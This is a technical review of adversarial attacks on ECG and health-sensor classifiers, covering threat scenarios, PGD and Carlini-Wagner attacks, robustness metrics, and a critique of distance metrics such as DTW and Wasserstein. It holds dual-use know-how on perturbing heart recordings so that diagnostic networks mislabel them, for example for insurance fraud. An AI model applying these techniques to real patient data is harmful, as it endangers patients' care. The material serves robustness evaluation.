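# Benchmarking adversarial attacks on health-sensor classifiers: distance metrics and evaluation settings

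## How health-sensor classifiers are attacked and how robustness is measured

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage sampled many times a second. Hospitals usually record twelve views of the heart, or leads, at once. Smartwatches, adhesive patches and small implants record a single lead, and they produce far more recordings than doctors could read, so developers train neural networks to sort them. In 2019 and 2020, several research groups showed that small, deliberate changes to the signal make these networks give wrong answers. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, still describe ECG networks as fragile, particularly against smooth changes that resemble the heart's own waveform.

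Two of the early ECG studies used the same public dataset, from the 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge. It holds 8,528 single-lead recordings with four labels. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) lists 5,076 recordings of normal rhythm, 758 of atrial fibrillation (a common rhythm disorder that can lead to stroke), 2,415 of other rhythms and 279 of noise. At 300 samples a second, a 30-second recording is a list of 9,000 numbers. The classifier uses that list to compute a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Han and colleagues used a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the challenge. On recordings held back from training, its accuracy averaged 88% over the three rhythm classes.

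Other body signals raise the same issue. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain activity and is used in brain-computer interfaces and seizure detectors. Watches record the pulse with light and movement with motion sensors, and people with diabetes wear glucose monitors. Most of these signals are time series with one or more channels, as Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in their review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*. Some systems combine several signals. In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020) attacked one that used eight devices to recognise eleven patient states.

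### Adversarial examples and who might gain from them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. The perturbation is the altered signal minus the original, sample by sample.

An alteration counts as an attack only if the signal's true label stays the same. If it turned a normal trace into one that any cardiologist would read as atrial fibrillation, a classifier that answered "atrial fibrillation" would be correct. Researchers seldom check the true label of every altered recording. They assume that a small enough change doesn't affect it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. The assumption makes it important to choose a suitable distance metric, the formula for how far the altered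 signal is from the original.

*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a cardiologist who alters patients' ECGs to get false claims past an insurer's checking system, and a hacker who intercepts recordings sent from a home monitor to a cloud service. Han and colleagues add that an attacker might want to bias a clinical trial. An arrhythmia misclassified as normal may go untreated, while a normal rhythm misclassified as an arrhythmia leads to needless treatment that can be billed for.

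A fraudster could also swap in another person's ECG. Chen and colleagues answer that ECGs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a system that compares each recording with the patient's earlier ones would catch the swap, whereas a subtle perturbation leaves the patient's own pattern in place. All of these scenarios are hypothetical. Running attacks is also useful when no criminal is involved, because it means searching for faults that random testing would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases.

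Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why tiny changes are enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n samples by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average absolute value of m. If an attacker raises each sample by a small amount ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, though no sample moves by more than ε. With 9,000 samples, the effect is 375 times as large as with 24. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same reasoning to hold.

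In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) attacked networks trained on 85 datasets and found that those trained on short series were harder to fool. The dataset with the shortest series, 24 samples each, was the second hardest to attack. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this at most suggests that short series make attacks harder.

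### Two ways to pose the attack

Let x be the original recording, x′ the altered one, y the true label, D the distance metric and L the loss, which is the measure of error that a classifier is trained to minimize. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019), a large comparison of attacks on image classifiers, sets out two formulations that cover nearly all the attacks in use.

The fixed-budget form looks for the most damaging change of a permitted size:

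maximise L(x′, y) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker may use. The minimum-distance form looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise D(x, x′) subject to the classifier giving x′ a wrong label

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each recording, while a minimum-distance attack gives the smallest distance at which it succeeded. A tester can use these distances to calculate the success rate at any budget ε, which is the share of recordings whose distance is below ε. A tester can also find the smallest successful distance for a recording with a fixed-budget attack, by rerunning it at different values of ε.

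Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so every practical attack is an approximation. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails at that distance, but an unsuccessful one may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack was weak or badly tuned. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, which may be useless if the attacks often fail because they are too weak. For example, their new attacks succeeded every time against a defence for image classifiers that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

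### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the weighted-sum argument turned into a procedure. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each of the 9,000 samples whether raising it would increase the error or reduce it. The attacker then moves every sample by ε in the harmful direction, all at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

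The method's only setting is the budget ε. It requires a single gradient computation, and its inventors valued it for its speed. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack in an evaluation, because many defences that stop it fail against stronger attacks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one large one:

1. Start from the original recording, or from a random point within the budget.
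2. Compute the gradient and move every sample by a step size α in the harmful direction.
3. Wherever a sample has drifted more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps, and if time allows run the whole attack again from other random starts.

The tester chooses the budget, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and these choices interact. Han and colleagues ran PGD with ε = 10, α = 1 and 20 steps, then a further 40 steps on a smoothed version of the perturbation. With those values, a sample needs ten steps to reach the edge of the budget. If they had stopped after five, the attack could have used at most half the budget, and the classifier would have looked more robust only because the attack was weaker.

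Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared a one-step attack with the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. Both attacks targeted the same network design with a budget of 0.1. Averaged over the 85 datasets, the one-step attack reduced accuracy by 43.2% and the iterative attack by 56.89%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's standing in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs, so it may not carry over to a 9,000-sample heart trace.

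The Carlini-Wagner attack belongs to the minimum-distance family. A strict requirement that the label be wrong is awkward for an optimiser, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty and minimised a sum:

D(x, x′) + c · penalty(x′)

The penalty is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, using the network's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. For example, if a recording scores 5 for atrial fibrillation, 2 for normal, 1 for other and 0 for noise, and the attacker's target is "normal", the penalty is 5 − 2 = 3. The penalty falls as the score for "normal" rises relative to the highest other score. The confidence margin κ sets how far the target's score must exceed that score before the penalty stops falling. With κ = 0 a tie is enough, while with κ = 2 the search continues until "normal" leads by 2. A larger margin generally requires a larger perturbation,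 but the resulting example is more likely to fool another model too.

The penalty weight c sets the balance. If c is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the recording alone and accept the penalty. If it is too large, the optimiser rushes to change the label and neglects the distance. On handwritten digits Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with less economical perturbations. Hence the procedure:

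1. Pick a target label and a starting value of c.
2. Minimise the sum by gradient steps.
3. If the attack succeeded, try a smaller c; if it failed, try a larger one.
4. After a set number of rounds, return the smallest successful perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each when they compared versions of the penalty. Few testers can run that many steps for thousands of recordings. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package, lists five settings: the confidence margin, the step size, the number of search rounds, the number of steps in each round and the initial c. It also mentions the shortcut of fixing c and skipping the search. Versions of the attack also differ in how they optimise. The original uses the Adam optimiser, while the version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*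 (2018), another package, uses plain gradient descent with a line search.

Chen and colleagues adapted this attack to the ECG. The image version has to keep pixel values within a fixed range, but they set no such limits on the voltages. They also replaced the usual distance with one that is smaller for smoother perturbations.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes as intended. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. If a classifier gets 880 of 1,000 recordings right and an attack flips 74% of those 880 (about 651), about 229 remain correct. The success rate is then 74% and the robust accuracy about 23%, not the 26% found by subtracting the success rate from 100%. For a given success rate, this gap widens as the classifier's ordinary accuracy falls. Studies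 also differ in which inputs they count towards the success rate.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label. Chen and colleagues used four labels and attacked all twelve possible pairs of true label and target. The choice of target can greatly affect how far an input must be changed. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, the average distance between the original and altered images was 1.94 for the easiest target for each image, 3.47 for a random target and 6.03 for the hardest. The attack succeeded every time in all three cases.

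Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and any defence. A black-box attacker can only query the model or attack a substitute. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attacks into three kinds. In the first, the attacker trains a substitute and relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model also succeeds on another. In the second, the attacker sees the model's output probabilities, and in the third, only the final label. Wu and colleagues describe the black-box setting as the most realistic and give the example of someone who buys a commercial brain-computer interface and probes it. The white-box setting suits an insider, or a designer testing for the worst case. It is also the more informative test of a defence, because robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies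 robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse.

Authors apply these labels inconsistently. Newaz and colleagues list the HopSkipJump attack as white-box, although they describe it as decision-based, and Dong and colleagues class decision-based attacks as black-box. It is safer to state what information the attack used than to rely on the label.

### Why one figure is not enough

Han and colleagues changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test ECGs that their network had classified correctly. Chen and colleagues, using recordings from the same dataset, reached 99.9% with their smoothness metric. These rates are not a safe basis for comparing the strength of the attacks or the robustness of the networks, because only Han and colleagues fixed a limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack by Chen and colleagues could enlarge the perturbation until the label changed, so a rate near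 100% is to be expected. For attacks without a limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance instead of the success rate. The two studies also used different networks and different distances. Chen and colleagues aimed for a chosen label in every case, while Han and colleagues did so only for atrial fibrillation.

The perturbation budget alone can determine whether a classifier appears robust. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) looked for universal perturbations, single patterns that fool the classifier on many people's ECGs, and report that a customary limit of 10 microvolts is too tight to produce effective ones. A tester who stopped at that limit could have called the classifier robust. Dong and colleagues found with image classifiers that the ranking of two defences can also change with the budget or the number of steps.

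A robustness figure for a health-sensor classifier is meaningless without its distance metric, attack settings and assumed attacker. The distance metric is the hardest to choose because the usual formulas come from work on images, whereas a heart trace is a curve.

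## What each distance measures in a signal

An attack changes the original samples x₁ to xₙ into x′₁ to x′ₙ, and the perturbation is δᵢ = x′ᵢ − xᵢ. Some distance metrics use only δ, so a given perturbation has the same size on every recording. Others use both the original and altered recordings, so the size also depends on the original signal.

Two ten-sample perturbations show how much the formulas' results differ. The constant perturbation adds 0.1 to every sample, which would shift a whole ECG trace up without changing its shape. The alternating perturbation adds 0.1 to the first sample, subtracts 0.1 from the second, and so on, which would add a fine zigzag to the trace.

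### Sample-by-sample distances

The distances that ECG researchers borrowed from work on images belong to one family, the Lp norms. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, gives the general formula:

Lp = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Four versions matter here:

- L0 is the number of samples that changed. It belongs to the family by convention, since the formula doesn't work for p = 0.
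- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one sample.

Both perturbations have an L0 of 10, an L1 of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, an L2 of √(10 × 0.01) = 0.316 and an L-infinity of 0.1. The distances are the same because none of the four formulas depends on the sign of a change or its position in the sequence.

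Computing each distance takes only one pass through the recording. But values can't be compared directly across norms or recording lengths. Changing each of 9,000 samples by 0.1 gives an L-infinity of 0.1, an L2 of 9.5 and an L1 of 900. An obvious change can also have a small L0. If three samples each jump by 5 millivolts, the L0 is only 3.

All of these distances except L0 depend on the units of the signal. This is a particular problem for L-infinity when a device records several channels, because a single channel can determine the result. Suppose a chest strap records an ECG in millivolts, with peaks of about 1, and acceleration in metres per second squared, where gravity alone contributes 9.8. A budget of 0.1 then allows a change of about 10% of the peak height in the ECG but only about 1% of gravity in the acceleration. If the manufacturer switches the ECG to microvolts, the same budget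 allows almost no change to the heart signal. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, avoid the maximum across channels because the channel with the largest values dominates the comparison when the channels aren't normalised. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation removes the units, but the budget is then a fraction of that standard deviation rather than a fixed voltage or acceleration.

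### The smoothness metric

Chen and colleagues wanted a distance that reflects the shape of a curve and is quick to compute. They took the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation and calculated their variance:

smoothness = variance of (δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δₙ − δₙ₋₁)

Despite its name, a higher smoothness value means a rougher perturbation. The constant perturbation has nine differences of zero, so its smoothness is 0. The alternating one has five differences of −0.2 and four of +0.2, which gives a variance of about 0.04. The metric distinguishes these two perturbations even though they have the same Lp distances. Computing it takes only one pass through the recording.

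This distance can be zero even when the recording has changed. Chen and colleagues describe the zero case as a constant added to the recording, but adding a straight ramp of any steepness also gives zero, because the differences between its neighbouring samples are all equal. Their own attack kept the altered recording at a mean of zero and a variance of one, which rules out raising the whole trace but not raising one part and lowering another.

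The smoothness metric is a variance, so its unit is the square of the signal's unit. Converting a recording from millivolts to microvolts multiplies its smoothness value by a million.

### The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance comes from the problem of filling a hole with a pile of soil of the same volume. It is the least work needed, where the work for each shovelful is its volume times the distance it travels. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, proposed applying it to heart signals. They treat the signal's values as mass, and the distance measures the work needed to move that mass between time steps.

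Finding the cheapest plan is usually an optimisation problem in its own right. Along a single line, however, there is a shortcut:

W = |δ₁| + |δ₁ + δ₂| + … + |δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ|

Each term is the gap between the running totals of the two signals at one sample. If the altered signal's running total is 3 units higher than the original's at sample 20, then 3 units must move between samples 20 and 21, which adds 3 to the total work. The total work is the sum of these terms, which a computer can calculate in one pass.

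For the constant perturbation, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and W is 5.5. For the alternating one, they are 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and so on, and W is 0.5. The smoothness metric gives the opposite order. Minimising the smoothness metric therefore favours slow drifts, while minimising W favours changes that cancel out almost at once. The difference in W grows with signal length. Over 9,000 samples, W is about 4 million for the constant perturbation and 450 for the alternating one.

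The formula measures the work of transport only if both signals are non-negative and have the same total. An ECG meets neither condition. Its voltage falls below zero in every beat, and an amount of soil can't be negative. Adding the same constant to both recordings makes them non-negative and leaves their difference, and therefore W, unchanged.

Unequal totals are a harder problem. If an attack adds 1 unit to a recording, that unit didn't come from anywhere in the original, so no transport plan exists. The formula still returns a number, but it depends on where the unit is added. Adding 1 to the first of ten samples raises all ten running totals by 1, so W is 10. Adding 1 to the last sample raises only the final total, so W is 1. In a 9,000-sample recording, W is 9,000 times larger for a blip at the start than for the same blip at the end, though both mean the same thing to a doctor. Scaling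 both signals to a common total would restore the transport meaning, but then doubling every value of a positive signal would give a distance of zero.

Wessell acknowledges in a footnote that the distance is undefined when totals differ, but defends the formula by saying it has worked well in practice. Wang and colleagues apply it directly to ECGs.

To support W, both studies show curves that look alike and have a large L1 distance but a small Wasserstein distance. Under the running-total formula, however, L1 can't be more than 2W, because every δᵢ is the difference between two neighbouring gaps and each gap therefore counts towards at most two changes. Wessell's example has an L1 distance of 24.0, an L2 distance of 2.45 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.25, but the formula would require a W of at least 12. The three figures do fit a uniform shift of 0.25 over 96 samples, the length of the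 recordings in one of Wessell's datasets, if the Wasserstein distance compares the values in the two signals without regard to their order. Under the running-total formula, such a shift would have a W of 1,164.

Two papers that are not about attacks use the same name for comparisons between collections of data. *FlowECG* (2025), which presents a generator of artificial heart signals, extracts features from real and generated ECGs and compares the two distributions of features. *TSDS-Toolbox* (2026) summarises each dataset by its average and covariance and compares the summaries. Neither result is comparable with W for a single altered recording.

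### Dynamic time warping

Every distance so far compares sample 50 of one recording with sample 50 of the other. Dynamic time warping (DTW) can also pair samples at different positions. The two first samples must be paired with each other, as must the two last samples. The pairing must keep the samples in order and include every one, but one sample may pair with several consecutive samples in the other recording. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference between paired samples across all permitted pairings.

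Holder and Bagnall (2026), in *Soft-MSM*, set out the usual calculation. Let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of pairing the first i samples of x with the first j samples of x′. Then:

C(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² + the smallest of C(i−1, j−1), C(i−1, j) and C(i, j−1)

The computer fills in a table of these values, and the last entry, C(n, n), is the distance. A path that only steps diagonally pairs each sample with its counterpart, and its total is the square of the L2 distance.

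Suppose a ten-sample recording is zero except for a spike of height 1 at sample 4, and the spike is moved to sample 5. Two samples change by 1, so the L2 distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. DTW can pair the third sample of the original with both the third and fourth samples of the altered recording, pair the two spikes, and then pair one of the altered recording's later zeros with two zeros in the original. The values in every pair are equal, so the DTW distance is 0. If the spike moves by three samples instead, L2 is still 1.41 and DTW is still 0, but W rises from 1 to 3. W does measure transport here, because both signals are non-negative and sum to 1.

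DTW also depends on the original signal. Adding 0.1 to each sample of a flat ten-sample line gives a distance of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the line instead climbs by 0.1 per sample, the distance is only 0.02, because nearly every raised sample matches the next sample of the original.

Authors differ on whether to take a square root as the final step. Holder and Bagnall report the sum of squared differences, while *TSDS-Toolbox* and *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a certified defence, report its square root. A budget of 0.09 on the sum is therefore equivalent to a budget of 0.3 on its square root.

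DTW isn't a metric in the mathematical sense, because the distance between two signals can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, a flat line (0, 0, 0, 0) is at distance 1 from a late step (0, 0, 0, 1), and the late step is at distance 0 from an early step (0, 1, 1, 1), but the flat line is at distance 3 from the early step. DTW can also ignore how long a raised stretch lasts, which is why the distance between the two steps is 0.

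A common safeguard is a window that forbids pairing samples more than a set number of places apart. Holder and Bagnall note that DTW can still stray from the diagonal within the window, and describe alternatives that penalize warping. One of them, amerced DTW, adds a fixed penalty for each step off the diagonal. The pairing that gives the moved spike a distance of zero under DTW takes two such steps, so amerced DTW would give it a distance above zero.

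### The cost of DTW and its differentiable version

For two 9,000-sample recordings, the DTW table has 81 million entries, and an attack needs a new table at every step. According to *Computing Continuous Dynamic Time Warping of Time Series in Polynomial Time* (2022), the best general improvement only divides the n² running time by log log n, which grows extremely slowly. No algorithm can do much better unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, is false.

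Speed isn't the only obstacle. A gradient attack needs to know how the distance responds to a small change in each sample, and a small change can make the cheapest pairing jump to a different one. Soft-DTW, which Cuturi and Blondel introduced in 2017, replaces the smallest of the three entries a₁, a₂ and a₃ with a smooth approximation:

softmin = −γ · log(e^(−a₁/γ) + e^(−a₂/γ) + e^(−a₃/γ))

Soft-DTW combines the total distances of all possible alignments between two signals, giving far more weight to alignments with small totals. As the smoothing parameter γ approaches zero, soft-DTW approaches ordinary DTW. A gradient step that reduces the distance moves each sample towards the samples it is paired with, in proportion to their weights.

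Soft-DTW values are hard to interpret as sizes because they can be negative, and a signal's distance from itself need not be zero. For example, comparing the two-sample signal (0, 0) with itself at γ = 1 gives −log 3, or about −1.10. Holder and Bagnall describe a correction, the Soft-DTW divergence, that subtracts half of each signal's distance from itself. The corrected value is never negative and is zero for identical signals.

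Soft-DTW, the smooth version, still requires filling the whole table. Chen and colleagues timed one step of their attack with three distances on the same type of cloud computer. A step took 12.28 seconds of processor time with Soft-DTW and 0.05 seconds with either L2 or the smoothness metric. At those rates, a 1,000-step attack on one recording takes about 3.4 hours of processor time with Soft-DTW and 50 seconds with either of the others.

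Belkhouja and colleagues avoid filling in the DTW table by picking a random pairing in advance and adding up the distances between paired points. DTW is the minimum of this sum over all pairings, so it can't exceed the sum for the one they picked. An attack that keeps this sum within the limit therefore keeps DTW within it too, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the recording.

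They also make the stronger claim that minimising the cost along the random pairing is equivalent to minimising DTW itself, and that the two values end up equal. This isn't true for every pairing. For example, a pairing can match all three samples of the signal (0, 1, 0) to the first altered sample, and the signal's last sample to the other two as well. The altered signal that minimises the cost along this pairing is (⅓, 0, 0), at a cost of 6/9, but DTW finds a pairing with a lower cost of 5/9. The cost along the chosen pairing is still an upper bound on DTW, which is what the attack needs to stay within its budget.

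### Fréchet distance

Agarwal, Ben Avraham and colleagues (2012), in *Computing the Discrete Fréchet Distance in Subquadratic Time*, explain the Fréchet distance with a dog on a leash. The dog walks along one curve and its owner along the other, each at any speed but never backwards. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. In the discrete version, two frogs hop from sample to sample instead:

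F = the smallest possible value, over all permitted pairings, of the largest gap between paired samples

*Approximating the (Continuous) Fréchet Distance* (2020) notes that DTW is defined almost the same way as the Fréchet distance, but adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest. A single bad sample can therefore determine the Fréchet distance, as it can L-infinity, while DTW accumulates many small mismatches.

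If F compares only voltages, moving the spike gives a distance of zero, as with DTW. The geometric definition treats each sample as a point with a time and a voltage, so moving the spike gives a nonzero distance that depends on how the two axes are scaled relative to each other. If one sampling interval counts as 0.01 and the spike's height as 1, moving the spike by one sample gives an F of 0.01. A study that reports a Fréchet distance for an ECG should therefore include the time scaling it used.

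The ordinary calculation of Fréchet distance also fills a table with n² entries, and the method of Agarwal and colleagues reduces the work only by a factor of about log n / log log n. *Constant Approximation of Fréchet Distance in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (2025) reduces the work further, but its answer is only within a constant factor of the true distance. Research on exact methods continues, judging by the title of *Shaving Two Logs for Discrete and Continuous Fréchet Distance* (2026). Wessell used DTW and Fréchet distance to measure finished adversarial examples, not to create them.

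### Distances on statistical features

Another approach ignores individual samples and compares summaries of the signal. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, give each feature S its own budget:

|S(x′) − S(x)| ≤ ε for that feature, in every channel

They started with nine features and settled on the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are). The first three overlap, because the square of the root mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. Computing the features takes time proportional to the length of the recording.

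On a flat line, the constant perturbation changes the mean by 0.1 and leaves the standard deviation alone, while the alternating perturbation does the reverse, so these features can distinguish the two. But none of the chosen features depends on the order of the samples, so shuffling the 9,000 samples of an ECG into noise would still give a distance of zero. The starting list did include autocorrelation, which depends on order because it compares a signal with a delayed copy of itself. Belkhouja and Doppa chose among the features by how well an optimiser could satisfy them. This doesn't test whether the features preserve the diagnosis.

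The table shows the results for both worked examples. The constant and alternating perturbations act on a flat line. The DTW values include the final square root, and the Fréchet distance compares only voltages.

| Distance | Constant 0.1 | Alternating ±0.1 | Spike moved one sample | Work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10 | 10 | 2 | n |
| L1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | n |
| L2 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 1.41 | n |
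| L-infinity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | n |
| Smoothness | 0 | 0.04 | 0.67 | n |
| Wasserstein formula | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 | n |
| DTW | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0 | n² |
| Fréchet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | n² |
| Change in mean | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | n |
| Change in standard deviation | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | n |

### A small distance is not an unchanged diagnosis

A small distance can indicate that the diagnosis is unchanged only if changes that alter the diagnosis produce large distances. Each formula that gives zero for some real change in the signal misses a clinically important change.

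Beat timing is the clearest example of a medically important feature that DTW can ignore. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation partly by irregularly spaced beats and the absence of the small P wave before each beat. If someone takes a recording of thirty identical, evenly spaced beats on a flat baseline and moves the beats to irregular positions, without changing their order or shape, the DTW distance between the two recordings is zero. The new recording may not meet every criterion for atrial fibrillation, since the P waves are still there, but its rhythm is no longer regular. A real baseline contains noise, so the distance would be small instead of zero. A DTW window limits how far the beats can move without increasing the distance, but at 300 samples a second, a window of 30 samples still lets each beat move by a tenth of a second.

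The smoothness metric gives low values to slow, local changes in height, even when they could matter medically. The ST segment is the nearly level stretch after each main spike of the ECG, and a raised ST segment can be a sign of a heart attack. The usual threshold is 0.1 millivolts in most leads. If an attack raises the ST segment by that amount in each of thirty beats over 30 seconds, easing in and out over ten samples, the smoothness value is about 6.7 millionths of a squared millivolt. An alternating jitter of 0.002 millivolts, a fiftieth of that height, has a value of 16 millionths, more than twice as large.

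A distance can also be large when the change is harmless. Starting a recording a tenth of a second later gives a large L2 distance but doesn't change the diagnosis. Lifting the whole trace by 0.1 millivolts gives a W of about 4 million over 9,000 samples, even though doctors read an ECG relative to its own baseline. A budget strict enough to exclude dangerous changes may therefore exclude many harmless ones, including some that would fool a classifier.

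Whether people notice a change is also separate from whether it matters for the diagnosis. A reader may see a zigzag in an ECG immediately and still give the same diagnosis, or may overlook a raised ST segment that a more careful colleague would report.

### The theoretical case for DTW

Belkhouja and colleagues argue that DTW suits time series better than L2, first because an L2 budget can admit signals that belong to another class. In the movement dataset WISDM, they found pairs of recordings from different classes no more than 2 apart in L2 distance, while standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of recordings. Belkhouja and Doppa report a similar pattern with L-infinity. In another movement dataset, HAPT, the Carlini-Wagner attack made several changes of 1.5 or more, while many recordings from different classes were closer together than that.

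These comparisons show that a budget of that size can't guarantee an unchanged label. A particular adversarial example may still belong to its original class, because an attack can move a signal by 2 without bringing it close to the other recording.

For a dataset called SC, Belkhouja and colleagues drew two maps that preserve the distances between recordings as well as possible, one for L2 and one for DTW. Recordings of the same class form tighter groups in the DTW map. This is consistent with earlier comparisons cited by Holder and Bagnall, in which distances that allow warping did better than traditional ones at classifying and clustering time series.

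The mathematical part is a theorem. For any budget δ, it says, the set of signals within DTW distance δ of x contains every signal whose squared L2 distance from x is at most δ, and others besides. The proof takes three steps:

1. Pairing each sample with its counterpart is one of the pairings that DTW may use, and its cost is the squared L2 distance.
2. DTW is the minimum over all pairings, so it can't be larger than the squared L2 distance. Every signal within the L2 budget is therefore within the DTW budget.
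3. For some signals, a different pairing is cheaper. These can lie within the DTW budget and outside the L2 budget, as the moved spike does for any δ below 2.

For the same budget, the L2 set is contained in the DTW set if DTW sums squared differences. The paper's general definition allows other measures of difference, and with absolute differences the containment can fail. For example, adding 0.1 to each of the 10 points on a flat line gives a squared L2 distance of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, but a DTW distance of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. At a budget of 0.1, the perturbed signal is therefore inside the L2 set but outside the DTW set.

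The claim that the DTW set is always strictly larger also has an exception. If the original signal is perfectly flat, warping changes nothing, and the two sets are identical. This matters little in practice because real heartbeats aren't flat, but it shows that DTW adds room for change where the signal rises and falls, which in an ECG means in the heartbeats.

The more serious problem is that a larger set of signals is not necessarily a more suitable one. Belkhouja and colleagues conclude from the theorem that DTW has a more appropriate bias for time series. Their argument starts from the claim that an L2 budget can admit recordings from another class. If it does, a DTW budget of the same size admits all of those recordings too, because the DTW set contains the whole L2 set, and it may admit more. DTW could avoid this only with a smaller budget, and the theorem would then no longer apply.

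When they built an adversarial example with an extreme pairing, one that matches a few samples of one signal to a great many of the other, the result didn't resemble the original. Limiting the DTW distance alone therefore wasn't enough to keep signals similar, so they excluded such pairings from their attack.

They also tested a classifier that gives each recording the label of its nearest neighbour under DTW. It was right for 38% of recordings in a dataset on atrial fibrillation, 56% in one on epilepsy and 63% in one on heartbeats. A neural network scored 40%, 95% and 70% on the same datasets. So on the epilepsy data, the nearest recording under DTW had the wrong label 44% of the time. That recording may still have been far away, so this doesn't prove that small DTW budgets are unsafe. It also doesn't show that L2 is any better, because the comparison has no nearest-neighbour classifier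 that uses L2.

The theorem shows that testing a classifier within an L2 budget leaves out many time-warped signals, some of which may deserve testing. Belkhouja and colleagues call these blind spots and designed their attack to find them. The attack's objective subtracts a fraction of the sample-by-sample distance, which pushes the altered signal away from the original in L2 distance.

Belkhouja (2024), in *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning*, still presents DTW as a way to construct valid adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat the point about the larger set and assume that a DTW limit preserves the meaning of a signal. In their example, a small shift raises the Lp distance from 0.2 to 1.4 while DTW stays at 0.2. Ignoring the shift is an advantage only if the shift is harmless, which in a heart recording depends on whether the whole trace moved or just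 a single beat.

A direct test would set the DTW and L2 budgets so that perturbations within each change cardiologists' diagnoses equally rarely, and then count the classifier errors that attacks cause within each budget. Using the same δ for both doesn't achieve this, because the two distances have different scales and the same value may not carry the same clinical risk.

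## Experiments that change the distance metric

One way to compare distances, since giving them the same budget isn't fair, is to tune each attack until it fools the classifier equally often and then compare the perturbations. Wessell did this in a 2023 undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University. The thesis covers 48 experiments with the Carlini-Wagner attack, one for each combination of three ECG datasets, four networks and four distances (L2, L-infinity, Wasserstein, and a mixture of L2 and Wasserstein). The data and trained networks are the same for every distance, so any difference between perturbations comes from the distance or from how Wessell tuned the attack.

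The datasets belong to the UCR archive, a public collection of time series, and each recording is a single heartbeat. ECG200 has two classes, normal beats and heart attacks, and 96 samples per beat. ECG5000 has five classes for the severity of heart failure and 160 samples per beat. ECGFiveDays has 136 samples per beat. All its beats come from one 67-year-old man, and the task is to tell which of two days a beat comes from. The networks are a multilayer perceptron, a small convolutional network, a fully convolutional network and a residual network. Their accuracy on unaltered test recordings ranges from 83% to 99.3%.

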